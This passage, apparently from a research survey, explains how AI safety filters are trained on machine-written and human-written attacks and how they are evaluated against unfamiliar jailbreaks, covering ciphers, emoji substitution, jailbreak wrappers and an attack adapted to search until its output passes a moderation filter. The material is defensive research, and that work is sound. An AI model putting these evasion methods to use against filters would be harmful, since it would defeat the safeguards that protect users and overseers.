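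Some other reinforcement learning algorithms that constrained the generator less made it collapse into rows of asterisks or repeated code comments. These outputs are easy to spot and remove, unlike a fluent prompt with the wrong label.

Projects with human attackers have other people check the labels, and machine pipelines need an equivalent:

- *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) also rewards a generator for prompts that the filter gets wrong, but starts from labelled examples and rewrites them in other languages.
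- *CHILLGuard* (2026), a filter for Chinese, has the generator rate each prompt's quality from 1 to 5. It combines this rating with the filter's verdict to sort prompts by difficulty before the next round.
- *BARRED* (2026) has several language models debate whether a generated text has the right label. Its experiments found that both this check and a method for covering the whole subject were essential for good training data.

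Synthetic prompts need a separate check for realism. Ilin and colleagues generated up to a million extra prompts, a fifth of them paraphrases and the rest newly written. Adding 100,000 raised the filter's F1 on ToxicChat from 0.49 to 0.59, but adding a million raised it only to 0.55. When they kept only the synthetic prompts that closely resembled real ones in meaning, as measured by embeddings, F1 rose to 0.77 with far less data. The real prompts came from ToxicChat's own validation set, so the result is evidence about fitting a filter to known traffic and weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks. *Fence* (2026) builds a similar check into generation, using a second model to distinguish synthetic texts from real ones.

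### Machines write and people label

*ShieldGemma* avoids the label problem by having people label the texts after a machine has written them. Google's developers had the language model Gemini list harmful topics and ordinary uses of a chatbot, such as emails and reports. Gemini then wrote prompts for many combinations of topic, type of harm, use and country. One combination, stereotypes about chefs in a report for a British reader, produced a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Whether that counts as hate speech is debatable, and human raters decide.

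The full process has these steps:

1. **Generation.** Language models write 50,000 prompts and 50,000 pairs of a prompt and a reply.
2. **Expansion.** One model reads a batch of examples and suggests how to make them more varied or more difficult, and another writes new examples accordingly. This adds 20,000.
3. **Human attacks.** The developers add 14,000 examples from conversations that people had with Anthropic's models.
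4. **Selection.** A program groups similar texts and picks from every group, mostly texts that an existing model finds hard to judge.
5. **Labelling.** Three people judge each of the 15,000 selected texts, and the majority decides. The developers keep 10,500 texts for training and 4,500 for testing.
6. **Identity swaps.** A model replaces words such as "Japanese" or "male" with others of the same kind, and the copy keeps its label. People remove bad copies.
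7. **Fine-tuning.** The filter learns to answer "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a text breaks a given rule. Its score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

The selection step saves the most human work, because people label only about a ninth of the texts. An earlier Google model estimates the probability p that each text breaks a rule, and the program favours texts with p near 0.5. A text at 0.52 is more useful to label than one at 0.97, which the model can already classify. The model can also be wrong when p is near 0 or 1, so a tenth of the selected texts come from those extremes. Selecting texts this way gives some of the benefit of attacking a classifier without training a generator to deceive one.

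The raters found 2,671 of the 4,500 test texts acceptable. Labeling every text on a harmful topic as harmful would have trained the filter to block many of those acceptable texts.

The middle-sized ShieldGemma filter was trained on about as much data as Llama Guard but scored an average of 10.8 points higher on AUPRC across two outside test sets. It was also built on a newer language model, so better data may explain only part of the difference. The developers warn that the filters can be too strict and may still treat the same sentence differently depending on which group it names. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google later used machine-generated adversarial images to train an image filter.

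### From a constitution to a filter

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers rely on machines for both the texts and most of the labels. The constitution determines the label before anyone writes the text. For a filter against chemical weapons, its harmful part lists topics such as obtaining or producing restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues divide the harmless part into three groups:

- harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of baking or how soap works;
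- harmless topics outside chemistry, such as making a sandwich;
- harmful topics outside chemistry, such as forging an identity card.

Forgery counts as harmless here because this filter has only one job, and the guarded model's own training has to deal with other crimes.

A language model trained to comply with every request writes queries on each listed topic, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Even this model sometimes refuses, so another model removes the refusals, which would otherwise appear in the data as harmful replies. Programs and language models then augment the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the instructions that precede the conversation, wrapping them in known jailbreaks, or combining these changes.

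The developers then add attacks from automated red teaming. They give a language model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and have it outline a conversation in stages, then fill in each stage. Many of these attacks get a harmful reply that doesn't answer the original question, and training on such attacks made the filters worse. So another model compares each reply with what an unguarded model would say and discards the attack if the two don't match. The developers also add a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

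Automated red teaming supplied less than 2% of the prototype's training data. Sharma and colleagues found that it helped the prototype but left it out of their second system because its supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden topics and confused the filter. Most of the training data is therefore rule-based and automatically edited, and very little of it comes from attacks on a target system.

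The last ingredient is a pool of ordinary harmless prompts and replies. Anthropic got these from contractors instead of using its customers' conversations.

#### Training a filter to stop a reply early

The input filter learns to read a whole prompt and predict a verdict as the next word. The output filter has to give a score after every token, so it needs a different loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(y,t_{1:T})=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\bigl(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\bigr)$$

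The terms are as follows:

- t₁:T is a reply of T tokens, and y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 otherwise.
- p(y = 1 | t₁:T′) is the filter's estimate, after the first T′ tokens, that the complete reply will be harmful.
- L_BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln of the probability that the filter gives to the correct label. The formula adds it up over all positions.
- L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It helps the network keep the language skills it already has, and λ sets its weight.

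Suppose a harmful reply has three tokens and the filter's estimates of the probability of harm are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The sum of their negative natural logarithms is 1.61 + 0.69 + 0.11 = 2.41. With estimates of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the sum would be only 0.91, so training rewards the filter for recognizing harm early.

But the system can't take back a decision to stop. If a harmless reply gets scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the user loses the rest of the reply at the second token, and the low third score makes no difference. Sharma and colleagues therefore replace each score with the highest one so far, here 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. Training on these maximums from the start is unstable, because only the highest-scoring position receives a correction. They begin with the ordinary scores and shift gradually to the maximums over the first three quarters of training:

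$$p=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'})+\omega\,\max_{\tau\le T'}\sigma(z_{\tau})$$

Here z is the raw score, σ converts it to a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1. In a test on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, 117 (about 1.2%) released harmful information before the filter stopped them.

#### What each part contributes

Sharma and colleagues took a tenth of the prompts from their trial with human attackers and ran them against versions of the system with different protections. They counted an attack as successful if the reply had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

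| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because many attackers had reworded the questions so much that even an unprotected model no longer gave the forbidden answer. The comparison still shows that the filters did far more than safety training. It doesn't show that the input filter matters more than the output filter, because the researchers added the input filter first, so it had more attacks left to catch.

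The harmless part of the constitution was essential for stopping attacks. Without the examples based on it, robustness fell by over 40%, even though the training data still included the pool of ordinary harmless text. Removing any one of the three groups of harmless topics also reduced it. When a filter clearly separates harmless chemistry from weapons, its owner can set a low threshold without blocking too many students. Early experiments also suggested that developers can reduce false positives by repeatedly finding topics that the filter wrongly blocks, adding them to the constitution and retraining.

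Filters built from a model with only general pre-training did better than those built from a model already trained to refuse harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the earlier safety training, which may teach a model to treat any talk of explosives as dangerous, for example, conflicts with the constitution's narrower definition of harm.

### Diversity or scale

Sharma and colleagues also varied the size of the filter, the amount of training data and the number of augmentations. The share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate generally rose with all three. Larger input filters also lost less performance on kinds of attack absent from training.

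In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) propose that varied examples and a well-chosen threshold matter more than model size. Their filter averages the scores of three small neural networks of an older type, with 47 million parameters in total. To keep the data varied, they took at most 8,000 examples from any source and set a minimum number of examples for each important kind of attack. They also added harmless prompts that look like attacks, such as short commands and innocent role-play.

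Their development history gives some evidence that training on more varied attacks helps. An early version scored an F1 of 0.46 on unfamiliar data, and adding new sources of attacks raised this to 0.87 with the same network. When they later had to drop some sources after a licence check, F1 fell by about 0.16, and longer training recovered only 0.02. For the final version, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.92.

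That last comparison used 50 prompts, all written by a language model, and the researchers looked for the best threshold on the same prompts. On 200 prompts from an outside test set, GuardNet's best F1 was 0.71. Two general language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached 0.83 and 0.81 without special training. Half of the outside prompts were harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 0.67. At its best threshold, GuardNet flagged 53% of the acceptable prompts.

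The results therefore support the claim that a small filter gains more from new kinds of attack than from longer training, but they don't show that varied attacks can replace model size. GuardNet's practical advantage is speed. It runs in about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than the larger models on the same machine.

ShieldGemma's results seem closer to the GuardNet hypothesis, because its versions with 2 and 27 billion parameters differed by less than 2% on the developers' own test set. But that test set came from the same pipeline as the training data, and the larger versions did slightly better on outside test sets. Size seems to matter most when the attacks are unfamiliar.

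### Cheaper attacks and shared blind spots

Machine-written data removes several limits of human attackers. ToxiGen contains more than six times as many texts as Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote. A small team can cover a new kind of harm by adding a line to a constitution and generating the examples overnight. Fewer people have to write abuse, although someone may still have to read it, as ShieldGemma's raters did.

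Machine-written training data creates a new problem, because the generator and the filter may have the same blind spots. In Anthropic's pipeline, versions of Claude write the queries and replies, check them, and serve as the starting point for the filter. If Claude misinterprets a slang term, the mistake can pass through every step. The automated attacks also start from jailbreaks that someone has already described. A human attacker with an unusual hobby or a different native language may try something that neither the developers nor their models would come up with.

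Machine-written tests can hide a filter's weaknesses. The GuardNet researchers tried a well-known commercial filter, which scored a perfect 1.0 on their 50 machine-written prompts and 0.0 on the outside set. Neves and colleagues think the filter had memorised public attacks, which the language model then reproduced when it wrote the test prompts. Another explanation is that the outside set contains mostly plain harmful requests, while the filter looks for attempts to override a model's instructions. Either way, the perfect score was a poor guide to how the filter would handle other harmful prompts.

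Using many different generators may help. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 open language models to write pairs of risky and harmless examples for its filter. But models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so their examples probably aren't fully independent.

How a generator builds its texts can matter as much as which model it uses. *NodeSyn* (2026) compares human-written queries about self-harm with machine-written ones that have a more complex structure. One filter let through 13.7% of the human-written queries and 56.4% of the machine-written ones. Filters that judged the chatbots' replies flagged more of the replies to the machine-written queries. This suggests that many of those queries were real attacks, not milder texts like ToxiGen's steered statements.

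## Attacks that were absent from training

A developer who calls a filter robust may be making any of three claims. Suppose a bakery wants to keep a cake recipe secret. It trains its filter on a thousand requests for the recipe, all in a cipher that shifts each letter three places along the alphabet. The developer might mean that the filter now blocks:

- seen attacks, which are the same thousand requests;
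- new examples of a known kind, such as other requests in the same cipher;
- new kinds of attack, such as a request in the form of a riddle.

A filter can memorise the attacks it was trained on, so blocking them is little evidence that it will block others. Most published scores measure how well a filter handles new examples of familiar kinds of attack, because developers usually test on a random part of their data that they kept out of training. But an attacker whose requests are blocked when written in a cipher will try another method, so anyone relying on the filter also needs to know how it handles kinds of attack that were absent from training.

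Whether an attack is a new kind or just a new example of a familiar kind depends on what the filter has learned. Morse code is a new kind of attack for a filter that has learned to recognise shifted letters, but not for one that has learned to flag any text it can't read. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing exactly what the researchers kept out of training.

### From text to emoji

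*HATEMOJI* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) started with a classifier trained on all four rounds of Vidgen and colleagues' text entries. Ten annotators again tried to fool the classifier with hateful and acceptable texts, and the only rule change was that every text had to contain an emoji. An emoji can replace the name of a group or a threatening verb. It can also turn a neutral sentence into a hateful one, as when someone writes that their new manager is a woman and adds a negative emoji.

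The model error rate had fallen to 27.7% by the last text round. With emoji, it rose by 35 points to over 60%, higher than in the first text round. After the researchers retrained the classifier on one week of emoji entries, the rate fell by 24 points. The next retraining lowered it by only one point. The table shows F1 on test entries from the three emoji rounds and the four text rounds.

| Training data | Emoji entries | Text entries |
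|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Text and one emoji round | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Text and two emoji rounds | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Text and three emoji rounds | 0.76 | 0.84 |

About 2,000 emoji entries produced the whole improvement and barely reduced performance on text. The starting score of 0.49 is somewhat low because annotators wrote the first round's entries to fool that classifier. But accuracy also rose from 78% to 88% after one round on a separate suite of 3,930 short texts, which the researchers built from templates instead of successful attacks.

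When an emoji replaced the name of a group in the suite's hateful statements, the text-only classifier caught 33% of them, although it caught nearly all of the same statements when the group was named in words. When emoji replaced both the group and the verb or insult, it caught 3%. One round of training raised these figures to 83% and 79%. This suggests that the repair took so few examples because the classifier already recognised the hateful statements and mostly had to learn new symbols for them. An attack that relied on an unfamiliar idea, such as a new conspiracy theory, would probably take more examples to fix.

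Kirk and colleagues conclude that the gains quickly level off, at least on short, simple statements. Three rounds may be too few to settle this, since Wallace and colleagues found that the advantage of attacking a retrained model appeared only after the fourth of their 20 rounds.

### New disguises, familiar answers

Safety filters did much better than this in one test of new kinds of attack, where Anthropic's constitutional classifiers raised the share of blocked jailbreak attempts from 14% to 95%. Sharma and colleagues built the attempts by combining jailbreak techniques from the research literature, methods their own red team had discovered, and changes to the text such as ciphers and translation. They discarded prompts that got no harmful answer even from a model without safety training.

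The 5,681 attempts behind the 95% figure used only techniques and text changes that were absent from the program that varied the training data. Some of these jailbreaks were entirely new, and others specifically targeted models protected by classifiers. No single text change got answers to all ten of the test's questions about chemical weapons.

Whatever technique the prompt uses, a successful attack still has to produce an answer about chemical weapons, and the output filter was trained on many such answers. It even did better on the held-out attacks than on attacks with familiar techniques. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. Only the prompts used new techniques, so the replies were not really of a new kind. The new jailbreaks were also more likely to make the guarded model write poor answers, which the filter probably flagged as suspicious.

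Before turning to classifiers, the researchers tried training a language model itself to resist attacks that had succeeded. In those early experiments, what the model learned did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

The 95% figure is limited evidence about future attacks, because the people who built the filter also chose the held-out techniques, and all the attempts pursued the same ten questions. The researchers also set the filter's two thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their own jailbreak dataset. That probably matters less, because two thresholds leave little room to fit thousands of prompts.

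### A steep drop on new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports a very different result. Young tested ten publicly available filters on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. The table shows the accuracy of six of the filters.

| Filter | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
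| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

The two sets also differ in their number of harmless prompts, with about 500 in the public set and only 10 in the new one. This doesn't explain why Alibaba's filter, Qwen3Guard, scored lower on the new set. Its overall results imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and only about a third of the harmful new ones.

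The mix of harmful and harmless prompts does matter for the filters that seem to generalise best. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices where new attacks are likely, because their accuracy fell least. But both wrongly blocked about a third of harmless prompts. A tendency to block raises accuracy on a set where 93% of the prompts should be blocked, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored 93%. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is more than Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell.

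More than half of the new prompts put a request in a professional setting, such as a thesis on ransomware or a company's security test. Some are plausible attacks, including a request for ways around two-step login checks. Others are hard to call harmful, such as Young's sample question "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" Nearly all the recorded errors in that question's category were prompts that filters let through, so Young apparently expected filters to block questions like it. Another sample attack is a customer's plea to return a purchase late because a grandmother has died. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but a filter built for a different policy could reasonably classify the prompts differently.

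Young suspects that some filters had trained on the public prompts, many of which had been online since 2022 or 2023, but acknowledges that the drop doesn't prove it. The filters may have learned the style of public jailbreaks without seeing these particular ones. The new prompts were also harder to judge from their text alone, since a student and a criminal can ask the same question about ransomware.

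In the test, two filters built from chat models also failed by replying to the user instead of giving a verdict. NVIDIA's filter did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some of these replies contained the harmful material that the filter should have blocked.

### Published jailbreaks against six filters

Most jailbreak research measures success against a language model with no filter around it. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran ten published attack methods against seven language models and also checked whether six filters caught the prompt or the reply. The attacks used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic.

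They conclude that nearly every attack method can be detected by at least one of the six filters, but give no percentage. On its own, this claim is weaker than it sounds, because one of the filters, Meta's PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request in a test without jailbreaks, and any set that includes such a filter will catch almost everything.

The other filters provide more useful evidence. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model used here as a filter, let through at most 9% of attempts for any combination of attack method and guarded model. It flagged 14% of the harmless requests, many of which were deliberately close to forbidden topics, such as a request for a history of bomb technology. It also took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per exchange. Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds and flagged only 6% of the harmless requests, but it missed up to 48% of attempts, depending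 on the combination.

None of these attacks was designed to evade the filters. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues changed one method so that it kept searching until its output also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. This raised the success rate from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% when there was no filter, and the average number of search steps from 2.0 to 3.4. The filter still made attacks harder, but its good results against the unmodified attack were a poor guide to its performance against an attacker who could see which outputs it blocked.

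### Why the results don't conflict

These studies all tested unfamiliar or at least varied attacks, but different things were new in each.

| Study | What changed | What stayed familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Emoji replaced or modified words | The hateful ideas |
| Sharma and colleagues | The disguise of the prompt | The forbidden subject and many of the replies |
| Young | The setting, and often the type of request | Very little |
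| Xin and colleagues | The jailbreak method | Plainly harmful requests, mostly from public collections |

A filter does well against a new disguise when the prompt or answer still contains something the filter has learned to recognise. Anthropic's output filter could check the answer for chemical weapons content. The filters in Young's test received only the prompt, and many of the prompts contained nothing clearly forbidden.

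The way researchers select attacks also affects the error rate they measure. Kirk and colleagues' annotators saw the classifier's verdicts and could keep looking for its weak points, which tends to produce a high error rate. Sharma and colleagues used a broad collection of techniques, only some of them aimed at classifiers. Xin and colleagues found both high and low error rates for the same filter, depending on whether the attack used the filter's verdicts.

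One filter could block 95% of a varied collection of attacks disguised in new ways, but do badly on ambiguous business requests and fail against a persistent attacker. A buyer who sees only one of these results could easily misjudge the other two.

### Repair after a few examples

A filter that fails against a new kind of attack may still be easy to fix. This is a separate quality from robustness, and it depends on how many examples the filter needs and how fast its owner can collect them and retrain. The number of attacks that succeed before the repair is roughly

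$$N = a\,m\,(d+r)$$

where a is the number of attempts per day, m is the share that the filter misses, d is the number of days before the owner notices, and r is the number of days the repair takes. Suppose there are 100 attempts a day. A filter that misses 60% of them and gets a repair within 3 days lets through 180. A filter that misses only 20% but goes 30 days without a repair lets through 600.

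Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a filter can learn from very few examples. They used six jailbreak strategies, including ciphers and gradual escalation over several messages. The best of their five repair methods works like this:

1. The owner finds one successful attack for each strategy.
2. A language model summarises the strategy and tries to write 1,000 similar attacks that ask for other harmful things.
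3. The owner trains the input filter on these attacks and an equal number of ordinary prompts.
4. The owner adjusts the threshold so that the refusal rate on the training data stays where it was.

Training the filter on machine-written copies of one observed attack per strategy reduced successful attacks more than 240-fold on new examples of the same strategies. The reduction was more than 15-fold on unseen variants, such as Morse code when the filter had seen other codes. Across both test sets, about 1.3% of attacks succeeded when the researchers used the copies, compared with 12% when they repeated the observed attack instead.

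The copies worked even though many of them were poor. In one case, the model was supposed to write a request about a bomb and instead wrote one about how to build an emergency alarm for the neighbourhood. Training on too many such mistakes could teach a filter to block harmless requests. The refusal rate on ordinary prompts barely rose, but those prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training examples, so the test may have missed some of the damage.

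Another of the five methods had a language model write search patterns that matched the text of known attacks. It also worked well on new examples of the same strategies but much less well on the variants, the same weakness that word lists have long had.

Peng and colleagues did not test whether learning six strategies helps against an unrelated seventh. Their method depends on the owner recognising a successful attack after the model has answered. They stress that rapid repair makes sense mainly when each failure does limited harm, or when an attacker needs many exchanges to do serious damage. If a single answer can do serious damage, the repair comes too late. An attacker who knows the repair method might also design attacks that exploit it.

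#### Repair without new labels

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the filter every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels. This cut misses over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and did as well as weekly retraining with human labels for every past prompt. Retraining a filter this way can work if attacks change gradually. Suppose people shared jailbreak A in March, a modified version B in June and a further modification C in September. The March filter might miss C but recognise B. Training on B would then make C easier to recognise, because the two differ only slightly.

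This fails when an attack is unlike anything the filter was trained on, because the filter labels it harmless and then trains on the mistake. For these attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that tests how a suspicious prompt affects a model. It separates the jailbreak from the harmful question, attaches the jailbreak to other questions the model should refuse, and checks whether the model answers them. This detector missed more attacks overall but caught some unfamiliar ones that the weekly filter missed. It also has a higher false positive rate, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to label training data.

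The study assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter or design jailbreaks to get past it. It also left out conversations of more than one message and attacks found by automated search. Its results are therefore evidence that a filter can keep up with jailbreaks shared online, at the rate new ones appeared in 2023.

### What a score on a fixed test means

Testing on a random split of the data is not enough to show that a filter catches even known kinds of attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a probe on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. The probe's AUC was 0.997 on official test sets from some of the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it.

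The probe had partly learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts. If all the business emails in the training data are harmless, a probe can score well by classifying anything that looks like a business email as safe, and it will then miss an attack hidden in one. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time from the model's internal signals. The problem also affected datasets that contained both attacks and harmless prompts, and giving some training examples more weight didn't solve it.

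AUC also ignores the threshold, and the chosen threshold may not suit new data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a stricter test that sets the threshold at a low false positive rate, removes prompts that appear in several datasets, and checks whether the threshold still works on a dataset left out of training.

An average score can hide how a filter fails. Suppose a test has 20 jailbreak methods with 100 prompts each. One filter blocks 19 methods completely and misses every prompt that uses the twentieth. Another blocks 95 of the 100 prompts for each method. Both score 95%. An attacker who discovers which method the first filter misses gets an answer every time. An attacker facing the second filter needs about 20 attempts per answer whichever method they use, and the failed attempts give the owner a chance to notice. Developers should therefore publish results for each method as well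 as the average.

Fixed tests are still useful for comparing two versions of a filter on the same attacks. Kirk and colleagues needed the old text entries to check that training on emoji hadn't made their classifier worse at detecting hate in words. A low score on a fair test is also clear evidence of a weakness, but a high score, as with HateCheck, rules out only the weaknesses the test covers.

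After one round of emoji training, the 88% overall accuracy of Kirk and colleagues' classifier looked respectable, but it labelled more than half of the neutral statements about a new manager's identity as hateful, even though they contained no emoji. The researchers could see this only because they had included those statements in the test suite and reported the results for them separately.

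## Contested labels and wrongly blocked text

Kirk and colleagues' classifier clearly mislabeled a neutral statement about a new manager as hateful, but many texts have no obvious correct label. Some readers see a comment that calls a religion backward as an attack on its followers, while others see it as criticism of an idea. Retraining needs one label per text, so someone has to choose, and the filter may then block users because of that choice.

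### How often annotators agree

Vidgen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Among pairs of verdicts on the same text, D_o is the share that differ. D_e is the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the verdicts among the texts at random. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

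Suppose two people label each text and half of all their labels are "hateful". Random pairs of labels would differ 50% of the time, so if the two people disagree on 10% of the texts, alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.8. If only 5% of the labels are "hateful", random pairs would differ 9.5% of the time. Alpha would then be slightly below zero, even though the two people still agree on 90% of the texts.

In the second round of attacks, three to five other annotators checked each original entry that had fooled the classifier. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.815 in that round, then fell to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth. Vidgen and colleagues call the later figures moderate and note that the Wikipedia attack labels had an alpha of only 0.45.

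Part of the drop comes from subtler content. The share of hateful entries that expressed animosity, meaning implicit or indirect abuse, rose from 15% to 24% and then 29%, and people tend to disagree more about such entries. Animosity also fooled the classifier more often than most other hate. By a rough calculation from the published counts, it made up 9% of the successful attacks in the second round and 23% in each of the next two. More than three quarters of the successful attacks in each round still used other kinds of content, so animosity probably isn't the whole explanation.

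After the second round, the researchers also banned template sentences, whose labels few people would dispute, and told annotators to take inspiration from real hateful content.

Alpha also reflected disputes about things other than whether an entry was hateful. Checkers could flag an entry as unrealistic, or agree that it was hateful but flag its type or target as wrong. The researchers counted these flags as disagreement with the label.

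Retraining a classifier can lower people's agreement about the labels of the entries it gets wrong, even if attackers never change what they write. Suppose attackers write 100 entries, and people would dispute the labels of 10. An early classifier gets half of both the clear and the disputable entries wrong, so 5 of its 50 errors are disputable. After retraining, it gets only 10% of the 90 clear entries wrong but still half of the disputable ones. That makes 9 + 5 = 14 errors, and the share that reflects disputes about the label has risen from 10% to more than a third.

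### What disagreement does to retraining

If six out of ten people call a comment hateful, four will disagree with a classifier that flags it, and six will disagree with one that passes it. More training can't remove this disagreement. It may even do harm if two similar comments happen to go to different checkers who give them opposite labels.

Vidgen and colleagues sent disputed entries to an expert, who made the final decision. This happened 760 times in the second round, 981 in the third and 967 in the fourth. Using an expert this way makes the labels more consistent, but the classifier then learns the views of a very small number of people.

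Disagreement over labels was probably not the main obstacle by the end of that study. The best macro F1 on test entries was 78.6 for the second round, 77.4 for the third and 76.0 for the fourth. If disputed labels had caused most errors, scores should have been much higher in the second round, when agreement was high. The classifiers were still failing on many texts that people agreed about, and more attacks can help with those.

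Machine labelling doesn't avoid the problem. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for reviewing logged chatbot conversations. A jury of language models labelled its 60,361 training records. The jury agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of replies.

Ovalle and colleagues also found how much labels depend on whose rules apply. They used two language models to compare the labels in public test sets with the policy behind the new filter, and both models flagged about 16% of the labels as conflicting with it. If the models were right, a filter that followed this policy perfectly would score about 84% on the original labels. The researchers removed the conflicting items before their main comparison. That comparison included the same two models, so the removal may have favoured them.

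### Weapons and hate

Experts can check facts when they apply a rule about weapons, but nobody can look up whether a joke is hateful. Sharma and colleagues based their list of forbidden chemical topics partly on Schedules 1 and 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, and a chemist can look up whether a substance is on a schedule. Vidgen and colleagues excluded attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals from their definition of hate. A website could include them in its own definition without making a factual error.

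Chemists would plausibly agree about weapons labels more often than annotators agree about hate, but only measuring expert agreement could confirm this. Much of chemistry is also dual-use, meaning the same knowledge serves both harmless and harmful purposes. Sharma and colleagues' filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in the much harder GPQA.

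The filters' limited ability seems to explain much of that 26%, since larger filters generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness. But some labels were also open to real dispute. Some people who attacked the prototype for prize money reworded a question about a toxin so that it seemed to be about an ordinary protein, and got high marks for the answers. Sharma and colleagues admit that, when grading, they had trouble separating harmless knowledge from information that would help someone build a weapon.

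The owner of a filter can settle some disputes over labels by setting a rule. Anthropic instructs its input filter to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the cipher contains. If the filter blocks a puzzle fan who is explaining a code to the chatbot, the block therefore counts as a correct detection and never as a false positive.

General safety filters cover hate and harassment as well as weapons, so the old arguments about what counts as hate speech apply to them too. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 filters and language models on 11 categories of harm. They used only clear-cut texts, and two of the three researchers approved each one. Even so, one filter from OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, caught 97.4% of the texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but only 71.2% of the hate speech. With 100 texts in each category,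 chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

Waibl and colleagues left hate speech out of their tests of replies and jailbreaks, because hateful prompts are mostly statements and a chatbot's reply adds little new harm. A hateful statement has already done its damage by the time anyone reads it, whereas most of the danger of a weapons question is in the answer, so a filter can wait and judge the answer.

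Weapons aren't always the easier category, however. When Ovalle and colleagues set their filter to flag 5% of safe requests, it caught 78.6% of all harmful requests but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. Their test may contain more borderline questions than *BELLS-O*, which excludes them by design.

### Filters that read a written policy

An ordinary filter learns its policy from labelled examples. If the owner changes the definition of harassment, someone has to relabel the examples and retrain the filter. A policy-reading filter takes the written rules as input along with the text, so the owner can edit the rules instead.

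OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in two sizes (120b and 20b), works this way. The developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model reasons about them in words before giving a verdict. OpenAI's download page for the model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, recommends it both for filtering a language model's inputs and outputs and for labelling online content, so one product can serve as both a safety filter and a hate speech classifier. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a similar filter that can either give a quick verdict or first explain which categories a text violates.

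OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was 46.3% accurate when it had to apply several policies at once. GPT-5 scored 43.2%, and the model from which OpenAI built the filter scored 32.5%. An answer counts only if it is right under every policy, so these figures understate accuracy on individual policies. For example, a model that judged each of ten policies correctly 92.6% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right in 0.926¹⁰ = 46% of cases.

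OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than the reasoning model, especially on complex risks. It also reports that reasoning about every text takes a lot of time and computing, so it uses smaller classifiers to choose which content a similar internal model checks. The model's written reasoning may contain made-up content, including rules that aren't in the policy, so a moderator can't treat it as a reliable explanation of the verdict.

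#### One policy, two readings

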